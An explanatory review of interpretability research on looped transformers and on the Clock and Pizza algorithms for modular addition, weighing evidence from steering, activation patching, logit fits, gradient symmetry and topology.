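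With one such map, the extra loop gave the next node 99.6% of the time, and with another it gave the node two hops ahead 98.2% of the time.

$J$ is unlikely to find the answer itself, because it changes each token's vector separately and so can't look up an edge stored at another token. Wu and colleagues also checked this directly by running two steered loops in a row. The answer was right 79% of the time after the second loop, but less than 1% of the time when they read it after the second map and just before the second loop.

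Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out what $J$ changes. An attention head computes weights, which determine where it reads, and values, which are the contents it reads. Suppose one run is at node C and its graph has the edge C→D. Another run is at node A, and its graph has the edges A→B and C→E. Without patching, the second run outputs B. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first run's attention weights, it output E, the node that follows C in its own graph, in 77.8% of cases. When they copied the head's whole output instead, it output D, the node that follows C in the first run's graph, in 80.9% of cases. So the weights determine which edge the head reads, and the values supply the node at the end of that edge.

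Whether the network moves one hop or two per loop also depends heavily on attention. Putting the attention weights from a two-hop run into a one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These figures are averages over three networks that Wu and colleagues chose because they showed both behaviors, so they may not hold for looped networks in general.

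Steering could reveal an algorithm that the network already had, or impose a new one. Wu and colleagues argue that $J$ selects from computations the block has learned. To test this, they trained five pairs of networks from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned only from the final answer, and the other also had to give the right node after every loop. They then trained the same kind of map for both.

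| Training | One hop with steering | Two hops with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Correct node after every loop | 100% | 13.2% |

For the networks trained on single hops, two-hop accuracy was not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten nodes. Training wouldn't matter this much if $J$ could impose arbitrary steps.

The six-loop networks provide further evidence for Wu and colleagues' view. In the three runs whose own answers moved two nodes at a time, applying the two-hop map twice gave the right node 85% to 98% of the time, while applying the one-hop map twice did so only 18% to 23% of the time. The maps work best in repeated use when they move as many nodes at a time as the network already did.

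But the steered loop is artificial, because it comes after the network has finished and $J$ was trained to produce a particular result. In the run that changed pace, repeated use of the one-hop map was right 99.6% of the time after one loop, 94% after two, 58% after three and 20% after four. An algorithm's update rule has to work on the states it produces, and this one soon fails to. The steering results are good evidence that the block can look up one or two edges in a single pass, but they don't show that the network ran a one-hop algorithm on the original question.

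### Looped language models

A language model trained on ordinary text rarely has a known correct value for each step. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* by using arithmetic such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the model should find 6 before 7. They tested Huginn-3.5B, which repeats a block of four layers between two opening layers and two closing ones. They told it to give the answer straight away and kept only 67 questions that it got right and whose results were all single digits.

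Lu and colleagues converted the model's internal state after each loop into a ranked list of words. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should have risen to the top before the final answer, 7. Instead, both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, and 7 generally ranked higher than 6. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, though they don't rule it out.

Lu and colleagues' readings also depended heavily on the method. Applying the model's output layer directly gave numbers after the first three layers of the block and unrelated words such as "friendships" after the fourth. Passing the states through the model's two closing layers before the output layer gave numbers after the fourth layer and almost none after the first two. Sesodia and colleagues add that in their own networks, the output layer showed the current node in only one run for each loop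 budget, while trained probes, which Lu and colleagues didn't use, found the staircase in most runs. The questions may also have been too easy, because a model can memorise the answers to sums this small and skip the intermediate result.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared Huginn with Ouro-2.6B, which runs all 48 of its layers four times. Their lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects a later layer on average, and uses this to translate the earlier state into words. When Ouro was given the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop, then "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, from the second loop on. For an easier question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top word by the end of the first loop.

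Ouro doesn't simply pass the concept "Italy" from one loop to the next, although "Italy" appears before the currency, as it would if each loop were one step. Training required Ouro to predict the next word after every loop, so its state at the end of each loop takes a form that the output layer can read. The lens did not detect "Italy" at the boundary between loops, even though the concept was present on both sides. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop rebuilds the intermediate result from what the previous loop left behind.

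In Huginn, the intermediate results stay readable. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appeared by the second or third of 16 loops and remained until the end. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again in every loop. When Wang and Reid cut off this input halfway through, the answer's typical rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to chance. When they swapped in a different prompt, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last few loops remained. Huginn therefore seems to keep recomputing the answer from the prompt rather than storing it in its state, and most of its loops on these questions don't advance a chain of steps.

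Wang and Reid also asked whether a looped model runs one program repeatedly or is just a deeper transformer that reuses its weights. They compared the lens's maps for different loops, matching layers by their distance from the end of the stretch each map covered. In Huginn, the maps ending at loops 8 and 12 were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.9991, where 1 is a perfect match. They take this as support for the view that the model repeats one program, but note that a layer's effect on the final output depends only on its depth, as in an ordinary deep network.

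Zhang and colleagues give a reason to be careful with that comparison. Once a looped network's state has stopped changing, its later loops look alike whatever it did earlier. In their networks, skipping a single loop never caused an error on an example the network had solved, whether or not the network generalised to longer inputs. "Tokyo" is readable in Huginn by loop 3, so loops 8 and 12 may both come after the answer has formed. Ouro fits this explanation too, since its loops are most alike at the end, when its predictions have mostly settled. Comparing the first two or three loops, where the answers form, would be a better test of whether the model repeats a step.

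## The Clock and the Pizza: evidence from outputs and gradients

Modular addition is addition that wraps around to 0 at a fixed number $p$, the modulus. A 12-hour clock uses $p = 12$, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A network for this task receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$ and gives a logit to each possible answer $c$. Its prediction is the answer with the highest logit. With $p = 59$ there are only 3,481 input pairs, so a network can be tested on all of them.

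Researchers can try to match a looped network's loops with an algorithm's steps. Many networks trained on modular addition, however, have a single layer, so there is hardly any sequence of steps to match. Researchers have instead compared the logits with the formulas of two candidate algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, and measured how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings.

### Numbers on a circle

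In both algorithms, the embedding of a number $n$ is a point on a circle:

$$E_n = (\cos wn,\ \sin wn), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, the numbers sit where they do on a clock face. With $k = 5$, each number sits five places further round than the one before. In both cases, 13 would land on the same point as 1, because a number's position depends only on its value modulo 12. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies, each in its own two dimensions of the embedding.

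*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including those that introduced the Clock and the Pizza. You therefore can't tell which of the two a network uses by finding circles in its embeddings or by reading $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$ with a probe. The algorithms differ in how they combine the point for $a$ with the point for $b$.

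### The Clock multiplies

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the Clock from a one-layer transformer that they had trained with $p = 113$. It adds the angles of the two points, using two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

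Every term multiplies a value that comes from $a$ by a value that comes from $b$. A transformer can do this with attention, because an attention weight can depend on one number and multiply a vector that depends on the other. The readout then compares the result with the point for each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The right-hand side is the Clock's logit. It equals 1 for the correct answer and is lower for all others, but with $p = 113$ the best wrong answer on any one circle still gets 0.998. Adding the logits from several circles widens the gap, because the best wrong answer differs from circle to circle. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

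A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions clearly worse, while keeping only those five improved them. This is strong evidence that the network uses these circles, but weaker evidence that it multiplies, because the Pizza uses the same circles and would also predict less accurately without one of them.

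### The Pizza averages

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer transformers with $p = 59$. Model B was standard, while Model A had constant attention, so it always gave both numbers the same weight and added their vectors. Without variable attention weights, Model A has no easy way to multiply. Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model B runs the Clock and Model A runs a different algorithm, the Pizza (one sentence in their paper swaps the two models). They presented the two algorithms as qualitatively different, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes this.

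The Pizza starts from the point halfway between the two embeddings. Since $\cos x + \cos y = 2\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\cos\frac{x+y}{2}$, and similarly for sines, this midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The bracket gives a direction at half the sum's angle. The size of the factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, and if the factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side.

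On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 6 lies halfway out from the centre towards 4. The midpoint of 10 and 10 is 10 itself, which is opposite 4. Both pairs add up to 8 (10 + 10 is 20, which wraps around to 8), and so does every other pair whose midpoint lies on the line through 4 and 10, away from the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

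To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network doubles the midpoint's angle, which takes both 4 and 10 to 8. It can do this without multiplying, because for any angle $t$

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The two sides never differ by more than 0.17. Subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates therefore gives roughly $|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}|\cos w(a+b)$. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The readout is the same as in the Clock, so the Pizza's logit is

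$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Absolute values are easy for these networks. Their neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and adding $\text{ReLU}(x)$ to $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ gives $|x|$.

Trained networks double the angle with many neurons instead of a few absolute values. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that if a neuron's input weights have the phase (the angle at which the wave starts) $\phi$, its output weights have the phase $2\phi$. The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

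$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

In their main example, the network's sums differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%.

Zhong and colleagues treat the factor $|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}|$ in the logits as the defining feature of the Pizza, regardless of how a network doubles the angle. The name therefore covers a family of procedures that share a pattern of outputs, and is less specific than an algorithm with a fixed state and update rule.

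### Why one Pizza is not enough

The two logit formulas differ only in that factor, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a clock face, four pairs with the sum 8 give these logits for the correct answer:

| Pair | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.866 |
| 2, 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 2 and 8, whose sum is 10, and of 3 and 9, whose sum is 0 after wrapping. For all these pairs, a Pizza with one circle gives every candidate answer a logit of 0, so it can't choose between the candidates.

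No two numbers are exactly opposite when $p$ is odd, but some pairs come close. With $p = 59$, the factor falls as low as 0.027, and a small error elsewhere in the network can then change the prediction.

Using several frequencies solves most of this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Model A's three main circles had frequencies 3, 17 and 44. On the circle with frequency 3, numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite, and the factor is 0.027. On the circle with frequency 17, the same numbers are only 43 degrees apart, and the factor is 0.93. Numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on that circle, and numbers that differ by 2 are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 44.

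Model A also had three extra circles, each with double the frequency of a main one. Zhong and colleagues call these accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so opposite points land on top of each other. The midpoint on such a circle already has the angle $w(a+b)$, where $w$ belongs to the main circle, so the network can use it without absolute values. The extra circle contributes

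$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

For opposite numbers, $\cos w(a-b)$ is −1, so this term supports the correct answer exactly where the main circle can't.

### Symmetric gradients

Zhong and colleagues used two scores to measure the differences between the algorithms. One score, gradient symmetricity, compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. Each gradient is a vector that describes how the logit would change if that embedding moved slightly. The score is the cosine similarity between the two gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), averaged over 100 random combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

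The Pizza uses only the sum $E_a + E_b$, so moving either point has the same effect and the score is 1. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The gradient of its logit for $a$ points towards the position of $c - b$ on the circle, and the gradient for $b$ points towards the position of $c - a$. Their cosine similarity is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages 0 over all pairs.

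Model A scored 99.37% on gradient symmetry and Model B scored 33.36%. A score near 100% rules out the Clock's multiplication, but it doesn't show that the network implements the Pizza, because any function of the sum of the two embeddings has symmetric gradients.

Model A's score confirms that it doesn't multiply, but its design had already made that result almost certain. Constant attention adds the two vectors, whatever the network then does with them. The only exception is a skip connection, a path around the attention layer that also passes on the second number's own vector. Model B's score is more informative because its design allows either result. But its score of 33% is well above the 0 of an ideal Clock, so Model B may not be a pure example of one.

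### How the correct logit varies

The other score uses only the network's outputs. Zhong and colleagues took the logit of the correct answer for every pair and checked how much it varied among pairs with the same difference $a-b$. They divided the average of this variation by the variation among all pairs, both measured as standard deviations:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the spread among pairs with } a - b = d}{\text{spread among all pairs}}$$

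They call $q$ the distance irrelevance. An ideal Pizza scores 0, even with several circles, because its correct logit depends only on the difference between the two inputs. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

An ideal Clock's correct logit is the same for every pair, so both spreads are 0 and the score is undefined. A trained Clock has a score only because it is imperfect, and a high score shows only that its imperfections don't depend much on $a-b$. A low score is therefore good evidence for the Pizza, and a high score is evidence against the Pizza but not for the Clock.

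Some of Zhong and colleagues' other networks show this. These networks had no attention and received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Their distance irrelevance was generally very high, yet one network whose embeddings formed circles had a logit pattern similar to the Clock's but not the same.

| | Ideal Clock | Model B | Ideal Pizza | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0% | 33.36% | 100% | 99.37% |
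| Distance irrelevance | undefined | 0.85 | 0 | 0.17 |

The boundary between high and low scores is also uncertain. Zhong and colleagues describe scores from 0 to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 as typical of the Clock, but use a cut-off of 0.6 to sort large numbers of networks, so a network that scores 0.5 could be classed as either.

When the two scores conflict, *The Clock and the Pizza* classifies a network as a Pizza if its distance irrelevance is low, and uses symmetric gradients only to rule out the Clock. This is sensible given what each score can rule out, but a network with symmetric gradients and a high distance irrelevance would count as neither a Clock nor a Pizza.

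### Looking at one circle at a time

When a network uses several circles, they compensate for each other's weaknesses, which makes those weaknesses hard to see. Zhong and colleagues therefore used a method they call circle isolation, in which they removed everything from the embeddings except one circle and ran the rest of the network unchanged. They found the circles with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Each circle spans two of these directions.

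With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the Pizza predicts. With three circles (the six strongest directions), it got 91.4% right. Model B got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on $a-b$.

Model B's isolated logits did vary with $a+b$, which the Clock's formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but its readout is inexact when it has only one circle. This would explain why pairs with the same sum get the same logit, but they did not test this explanation.

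The accompanying pizzas mattered little in the finished Model A. They reached only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, and removing them lowered the network's accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. The 99.7% is higher than the 91.4% with six directions, perhaps because removing three circles leaves the weaker parts of the embedding in place. Zhong and colleagues think that these circles help early in training and that weight decay, which steadily shrinks unneeded weights, later makes them unimportant.

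Zhong and colleagues also compared the isolated logits directly with the two formulas, calculating all 205,379 logits that each formula predicts for each of Model A's main circles. The Pizza's formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in the network's isolated logits, and the Clock's explained 75.4% to 75.6%.

The Clock's 75% is only weak support for it, because the two formulas are so similar that each fits the other's logits quite well. The extra factor changes the height of the waves but not the position of their peaks. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated ideal logits for each algorithm and found that either formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's. The Clock's formula would therefore score about 80% even on a perfect Pizza, so only scores above that help distinguish the two. Model A's 99% is strong evidence because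 it leaves almost no variance unexplained.

### Outputs that point to the wrong candidate

Without isolation, the same kind of fit can favour the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with constant attention, the design that produced the Pizza in Model A. In their main example, the Clock's formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits, while the Pizza's explained only 86%.

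They then split each neuron's output into two parts, using $\text{ReLU}(x) = (x + |x|)/2$. When they kept only the contribution of the absolute values, the Pizza's formula explained 99% and the Clock's 85%. So the network did run the Pizza, but its other parts changed the logits enough to hide the pattern.

The cause was the same correction that the accompanying pizzas make. In about 84% of neurons across the 151 networks, the second-strongest frequency was double the strongest. On a clock face, adding the correction with a weight of 0.4 (a figure chosen only for illustration) has this effect on the correct logit for the sum 8:

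| Pair | Pizza alone | Correction | Pizza + 0.4 × correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.60 |
| 3, 5 | 0.866 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2, 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 1, 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The logits now range from 0.4 to 0.7 instead of 0 to 1. They are much closer to the Clock's constant value, although the network still works from midpoints. Learning such a correction helps a network because it fixes the pairs that the Pizza gets wrong. Weight decay may explain why the correction remained active in these networks but not in Model A, since Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01 and Zhong and colleagues set it to 2. The networks differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

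This result weakens some of the earlier evidence for the Clock. The 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues found is well above the 81% that a pure Pizza would give, but below the 98% of a network that runs a corrected Pizza. They also kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that match $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, and the network's loss (its prediction error) fell by 77%. But this change would not break a Pizza either, because it would replace the varying factor with its average, about 0.64, and leave the Clock's logits at a smaller size.

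A more careful way to use the formulas is to measure how much variance one explains beyond the other. Sager and colleagues did this for networks with $p = 31$ they had trained with many different methods. Adding the Pizza's formula to the Clock's never increased the variance explained by more than 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for ideal Pizza logits. Distance irrelevance was also high, between 0.976 and 0.990, in the three kinds of network they examined most closely.

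Together these results rule out the Pizza for those networks, but the evidence for the Clock is less complete. In networks trained by the standard method, the Clock's formula explained only 57% of the variance, although the fitted formula alone correctly classified every pair outside the training data. The networks also had no attention and received the two numbers side by side, like the networks of Zhong and colleagues that had a high distance irrelevance without matching the Clock.

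Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, recalculated both scores for many more networks, using every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. Networks with constant attention and networks with standard attention overlapped on both scores, but gradient symmetricity separated them better than distance irrelevance did.

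This overlap is less serious than it would be if each design always led to one algorithm, because a network with standard attention can also score as a Pizza. A bigger concern is that the scores may only detect whether a neuron responds to $a$ and $b$ with the same phase. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer this because networks that add the embeddings scored at one extreme and networks that place them side by side scored at the other. If they are right, a low or middling gradient symmetricity shows that a network treats the two inputs differently, which many algorithms other than the Clock might do.

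### What changes the solution

To see when networks learn each solution, Zhong and colleagues varied the design continuously between Model A and Model B. They mixed ordinary attention weights with constant ones in a proportion $\alpha$, the attention rate:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1 - \alpha) J$$

Here $M$ holds the network's own attention weights and $J$ is a matrix of ones. An attention rate of 0 gives Model A and a rate of 1 gives Model B. "The Clock and the Pizza" reports results for one-layer transformers trained with random attention rates. Some had a fixed width (the number of values in each vector) of 128, and others had widths from 32 to 512. The analysis includes only networks that got every validation pair right.

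At a fixed width, the networks' scores changed abruptly from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks changed at a higher attention rate, and on a plot of width against attention rate, the boundary between the two regions was almost a straight line. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to attention mattering relatively less in wider networks, because widening gives the other layers longer vectors to work with while each attention weight remains a single number.

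The boundary suggested that a wide enough network would learn the Pizza even with full attention. Several attempts at a width of 1,024 produced one such network, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. This is better evidence than Model A's almost identical scores, because nothing in the design forced this network to add the two vectors. The result also shows that you can't infer the algorithm from the type of attention alone.

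Some networks near the boundary may use both algorithms. A network can process each circle separately, so it could use the Clock on some and the Pizza on others, and its overall scores would reflect the mixture. The solution can also change during training. In one network with full attention, a pattern like the Pizza's appeared early and gradually faded. A score therefore describes a network at one point in its training, so a low distance irrelevance early on doesn't show that the finished network will use the Pizza.

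Most of the successful networks were neither Clocks nor Pizzas. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if its four strongest embedding directions matched pure waves almost perfectly (at least 99.5% on their measure). Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers passed, and the main plots of the sweep leave out the rest. The pass rate was 9.95% for transformers with two layers, 11.55% for those with three and 6.08% for those with four. The threshold is strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had slightly distorted circles. Others clearly arranged the numbers differently, such as along a line or on a looping three-dimensional curve.

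Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study, and their measures offer little help with them. Anyone can calculate both scores for any network, but interpreting them requires already knowing what scores the Clock and the Pizza would give. Circle isolation can be used only on a network that has a circle, and the variance test requires a candidate formula, which the researchers lacked for about two-thirds of the one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly.

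## Whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms or one

Zhong and colleagues could not classify the networks whose embeddings formed lines or looping curves instead of circles. McCracken and colleagues, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, attribute such shapes to the way the embeddings are plotted. Researchers usually plot them along two principal directions at a time. If both directions belong to the same frequency, the numbers form a circle, and if they belong to different frequencies, the numbers trace a looping curve. So some of the unclassified networks may have had circular embeddings too.

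McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In December 2025, several of the same researchers argued that trained networks don't use the Clock at all.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The exact theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 1 when divided by 5. The remainder of 2 allows 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, while the remainder of 1 allows 1, 6 and 11. Only 11 is on both lists. This works because 3 and 5 have no common factor and multiply to 15.

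Addition modulo 15 therefore splits into two smaller additions. To add 7 and 4, you add their remainders after division by 3 (1 + 1 = 2) and by 5 (2 + 4 = 6, which wraps around to 1), then find the number below 15 with those remainders, which is 11.

Evenly spaced lists such as 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 are examples of cosets. A network could use one group of neurons for each factor of the modulus, with each group narrowing the answer to a coset. But Zhong and colleagues used the modulus 59, which is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors.

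McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are neighbours around a circle. Model A, the original Pizza network, has a circle with frequency 15. (Zhong and colleagues list the frequency as 44, which is 59 − 15 and gives the same circle in the opposite direction.) Since 15 × 4 = 60, which wraps around to 1, numbers that differ by 4 are neighbours on this circle, so 22, 26, 30, 34, 38 form an approximate coset.

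In their model, a neuron receives $\cos w(a-s) + \cos w(b-t)$ and supports each answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos w(c-s-t)$. If $s = 10$ and $t = 20$, the neuron is most active for the inputs 10 and 20 and gives the most support to 30. The inputs 14 and 24 are each one place further round the circle than 10 and 20, so the neuron is almost as active for them. Their sum, 38, is two places from 30 and gets 98% as much support as 30 does. The input 11 is a quarter of a turn from 10 and contributes almost nothing to what the neuron receives.

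Many neurons with different values of $s$ and $t$ share each frequency, and their combined contribution to the score for $c$ is roughly proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$. On Model A's three main circles, neighbouring numbers differ by 20, 7 and 4. If each circle contributes a perfect cosine of height 1, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94.

But adding scores is a looser procedure than finding the overlap between cosets. In the exact theorem, failing one condition eliminates a candidate. In this example, the runner-up differs from the correct answer by 20 and gets only 0.08 from one of the circles, yet it still comes second because the other two give it high scores.

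Some of the direct evidence comes from the original networks. In Model A, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. When the numbers are put in circle order, neurons from Model A look almost identical to neurons from Model B, the original Clock network.

McCracken and colleagues also trained networks with one to four layers under many settings. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% in most settings. Separate waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough for the first layer, but later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$, which a network can get by multiplying the separate waves.

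The number of frequencies is weaker evidence. A probabilistic estimate suggests that about $\ln n$ frequencies are enough for modulus $n$, or about four for 59, and the number in trained networks grew roughly logarithmically. This growth doesn't favour either account, because a Clock also needs several circles to separate the answers.

Composite moduli offer a better test because they allow exact cosets. With modulus 66 (2 × 3 × 11), networks of every design used frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others. But with modulus 91 (7 × 13), networks trained from 100,000 random starts used all frequencies about equally often. The pattern at 66 is therefore not a general rule, and it would be risky to conclude from it that training favors solutions based on the exact theorem.

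The definition also allows an approximate coset to be a run of almost any length, so any neuron that follows a single wave is active on one, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. Saying that neurons use approximate cosets therefore adds little to the finding that they follow waves of one frequency.

### Discs, circles and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and asked what shape their inputs form as $a$ and $b$ vary. If a neuron's two waves have the same phase $\phi$, its input is

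$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi) = (\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

The brackets contain the two coordinates of $E_a + E_b$. The neurons' inputs carry only these two numbers, however many neurons there are. The possible values fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases for $a$ and $b$ are independent, the inputs carry both points separately and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In an ideal Clock, attention has already added the angles, so the inputs would form a circle.

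Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that neurons of this kind can't produce the Clock's circle. But the formula for these neurons has no products of $a$ and $b$, so the proof rules out the Clock by assumption. Their argument therefore depends on how well real neurons fit the formula.

They compared four designs with modulus 59: constant attention, standard attention, and two designs without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that places them side by side. The main text gives 703 as the total number of single-layer networks, but the appendix gives it as the number for each design.

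For each neuron, they found the inputs that made it most active to see how closely its two phases agree. They then compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Constant and standard attention differed by 0.02 to 0.03, while both differed from the side-by-side design by 0.17 to 0.21.

The topological comparison used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, its loops and its enclosed hollows:

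| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

They calculated these for 100 networks of each design at each of three depths. In the first layer, both attention designs mostly gave discs, as did the networks that add the embeddings. The side-by-side networks gave a torus. Later layers gave circles or discs. Even in Model B, two directions captured more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons, and the inputs formed a disc.

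Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that networks learn the same algorithm with constant attention as with standard attention, so "Clock" and "Pizza" don't describe two different kinds of trained network. In their view, the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

### Do the two positions conflict?

The Clock and the Pizza are different procedures on paper. The Clock has to multiply and the Pizza doesn't, and only the Pizza fails on numbers opposite each other on the circle when it has a single circle. The Clock also maps all pairs with the same sum to the same point, while the Pizza's midpoints for those pairs can differ. If an algorithm is defined by its intermediate states and its update rule, these are two algorithms.

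McCracken and colleagues don't deny any of this. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to breadth-first search written with a linked list or a queue. They also refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what problem a system solves, which algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry that out. They place their account at the level of the problem, despite calling it an abstract algorithm. The account is a template in which the network picks several frequencies, scores every answer on each, and adds up the scores. It doesn't specify how the network computes the scores, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ, so it is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found.

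The disagreement over whether the Clock occurs is real, because it is about what trained networks do. Some of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results count against the claim that it doesn't. The discrepancy between constant and standard attention was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, far more than the 0.208 for distance irrelevance. A few neurons in the networks with standard attention also responded partly to $a+b$ directly, which requires something like multiplication. The researchers also infer from the gradient scores that neither attention design simply adds the embeddings, which is hard to reconcile with a main result that groups both designs with networks that do.

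A network could have both a disc and asymmetric gradients. The disc describes the neurons' inputs only for pairs of actual numbers, while the gradients also reflect small moves to positions that no number occupies. Attention may respond to such moves even if it has little effect on real inputs. The small part of the variance outside the disc might also matter, since variance measures a signal's size, not how much the answer depends on it.

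One way to settle this for Model B would be to remove everything outside the disc from its first-layer inputs and retest it with one circle at a time. If it then failed on nearly opposite numbers, the multiplication must have been contributing to its accuracy. If its accuracy didn't change, calling it a Clock would be hard to justify. The evidence so far suggests that networks with standard attention are rarely pure Clocks, but not that they are all pure Pizzas.

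### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about networks that combine permutations (reorderings). The input is two permutations of five objects, $x$ and $y$, and the network has to output the single permutation $xy$ that has the same effect as $y$ followed by $x$. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Permutations with this operation form what mathematicians call a group, as do the numbers under modular addition.

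Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that generalizes the Clock. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each element so that $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. The network looks up the matrices for $x$ and $y$, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each candidate answer $z$ the logit

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big)$$

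Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $z^{-1}$ is the reshuffle that undoes $z$. The logit is highest when $z = xy$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the formula gives $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is twice the Clock's logit.

In one of their networks for five objects, representations explained 99.9% of the variance in the embeddings but only 59% in the logits. The product $\rho(xy)$ explained 12% of the variance in the hidden layer. This is good evidence that the network looks up something related to the representation matrices, but not that it multiplies them.

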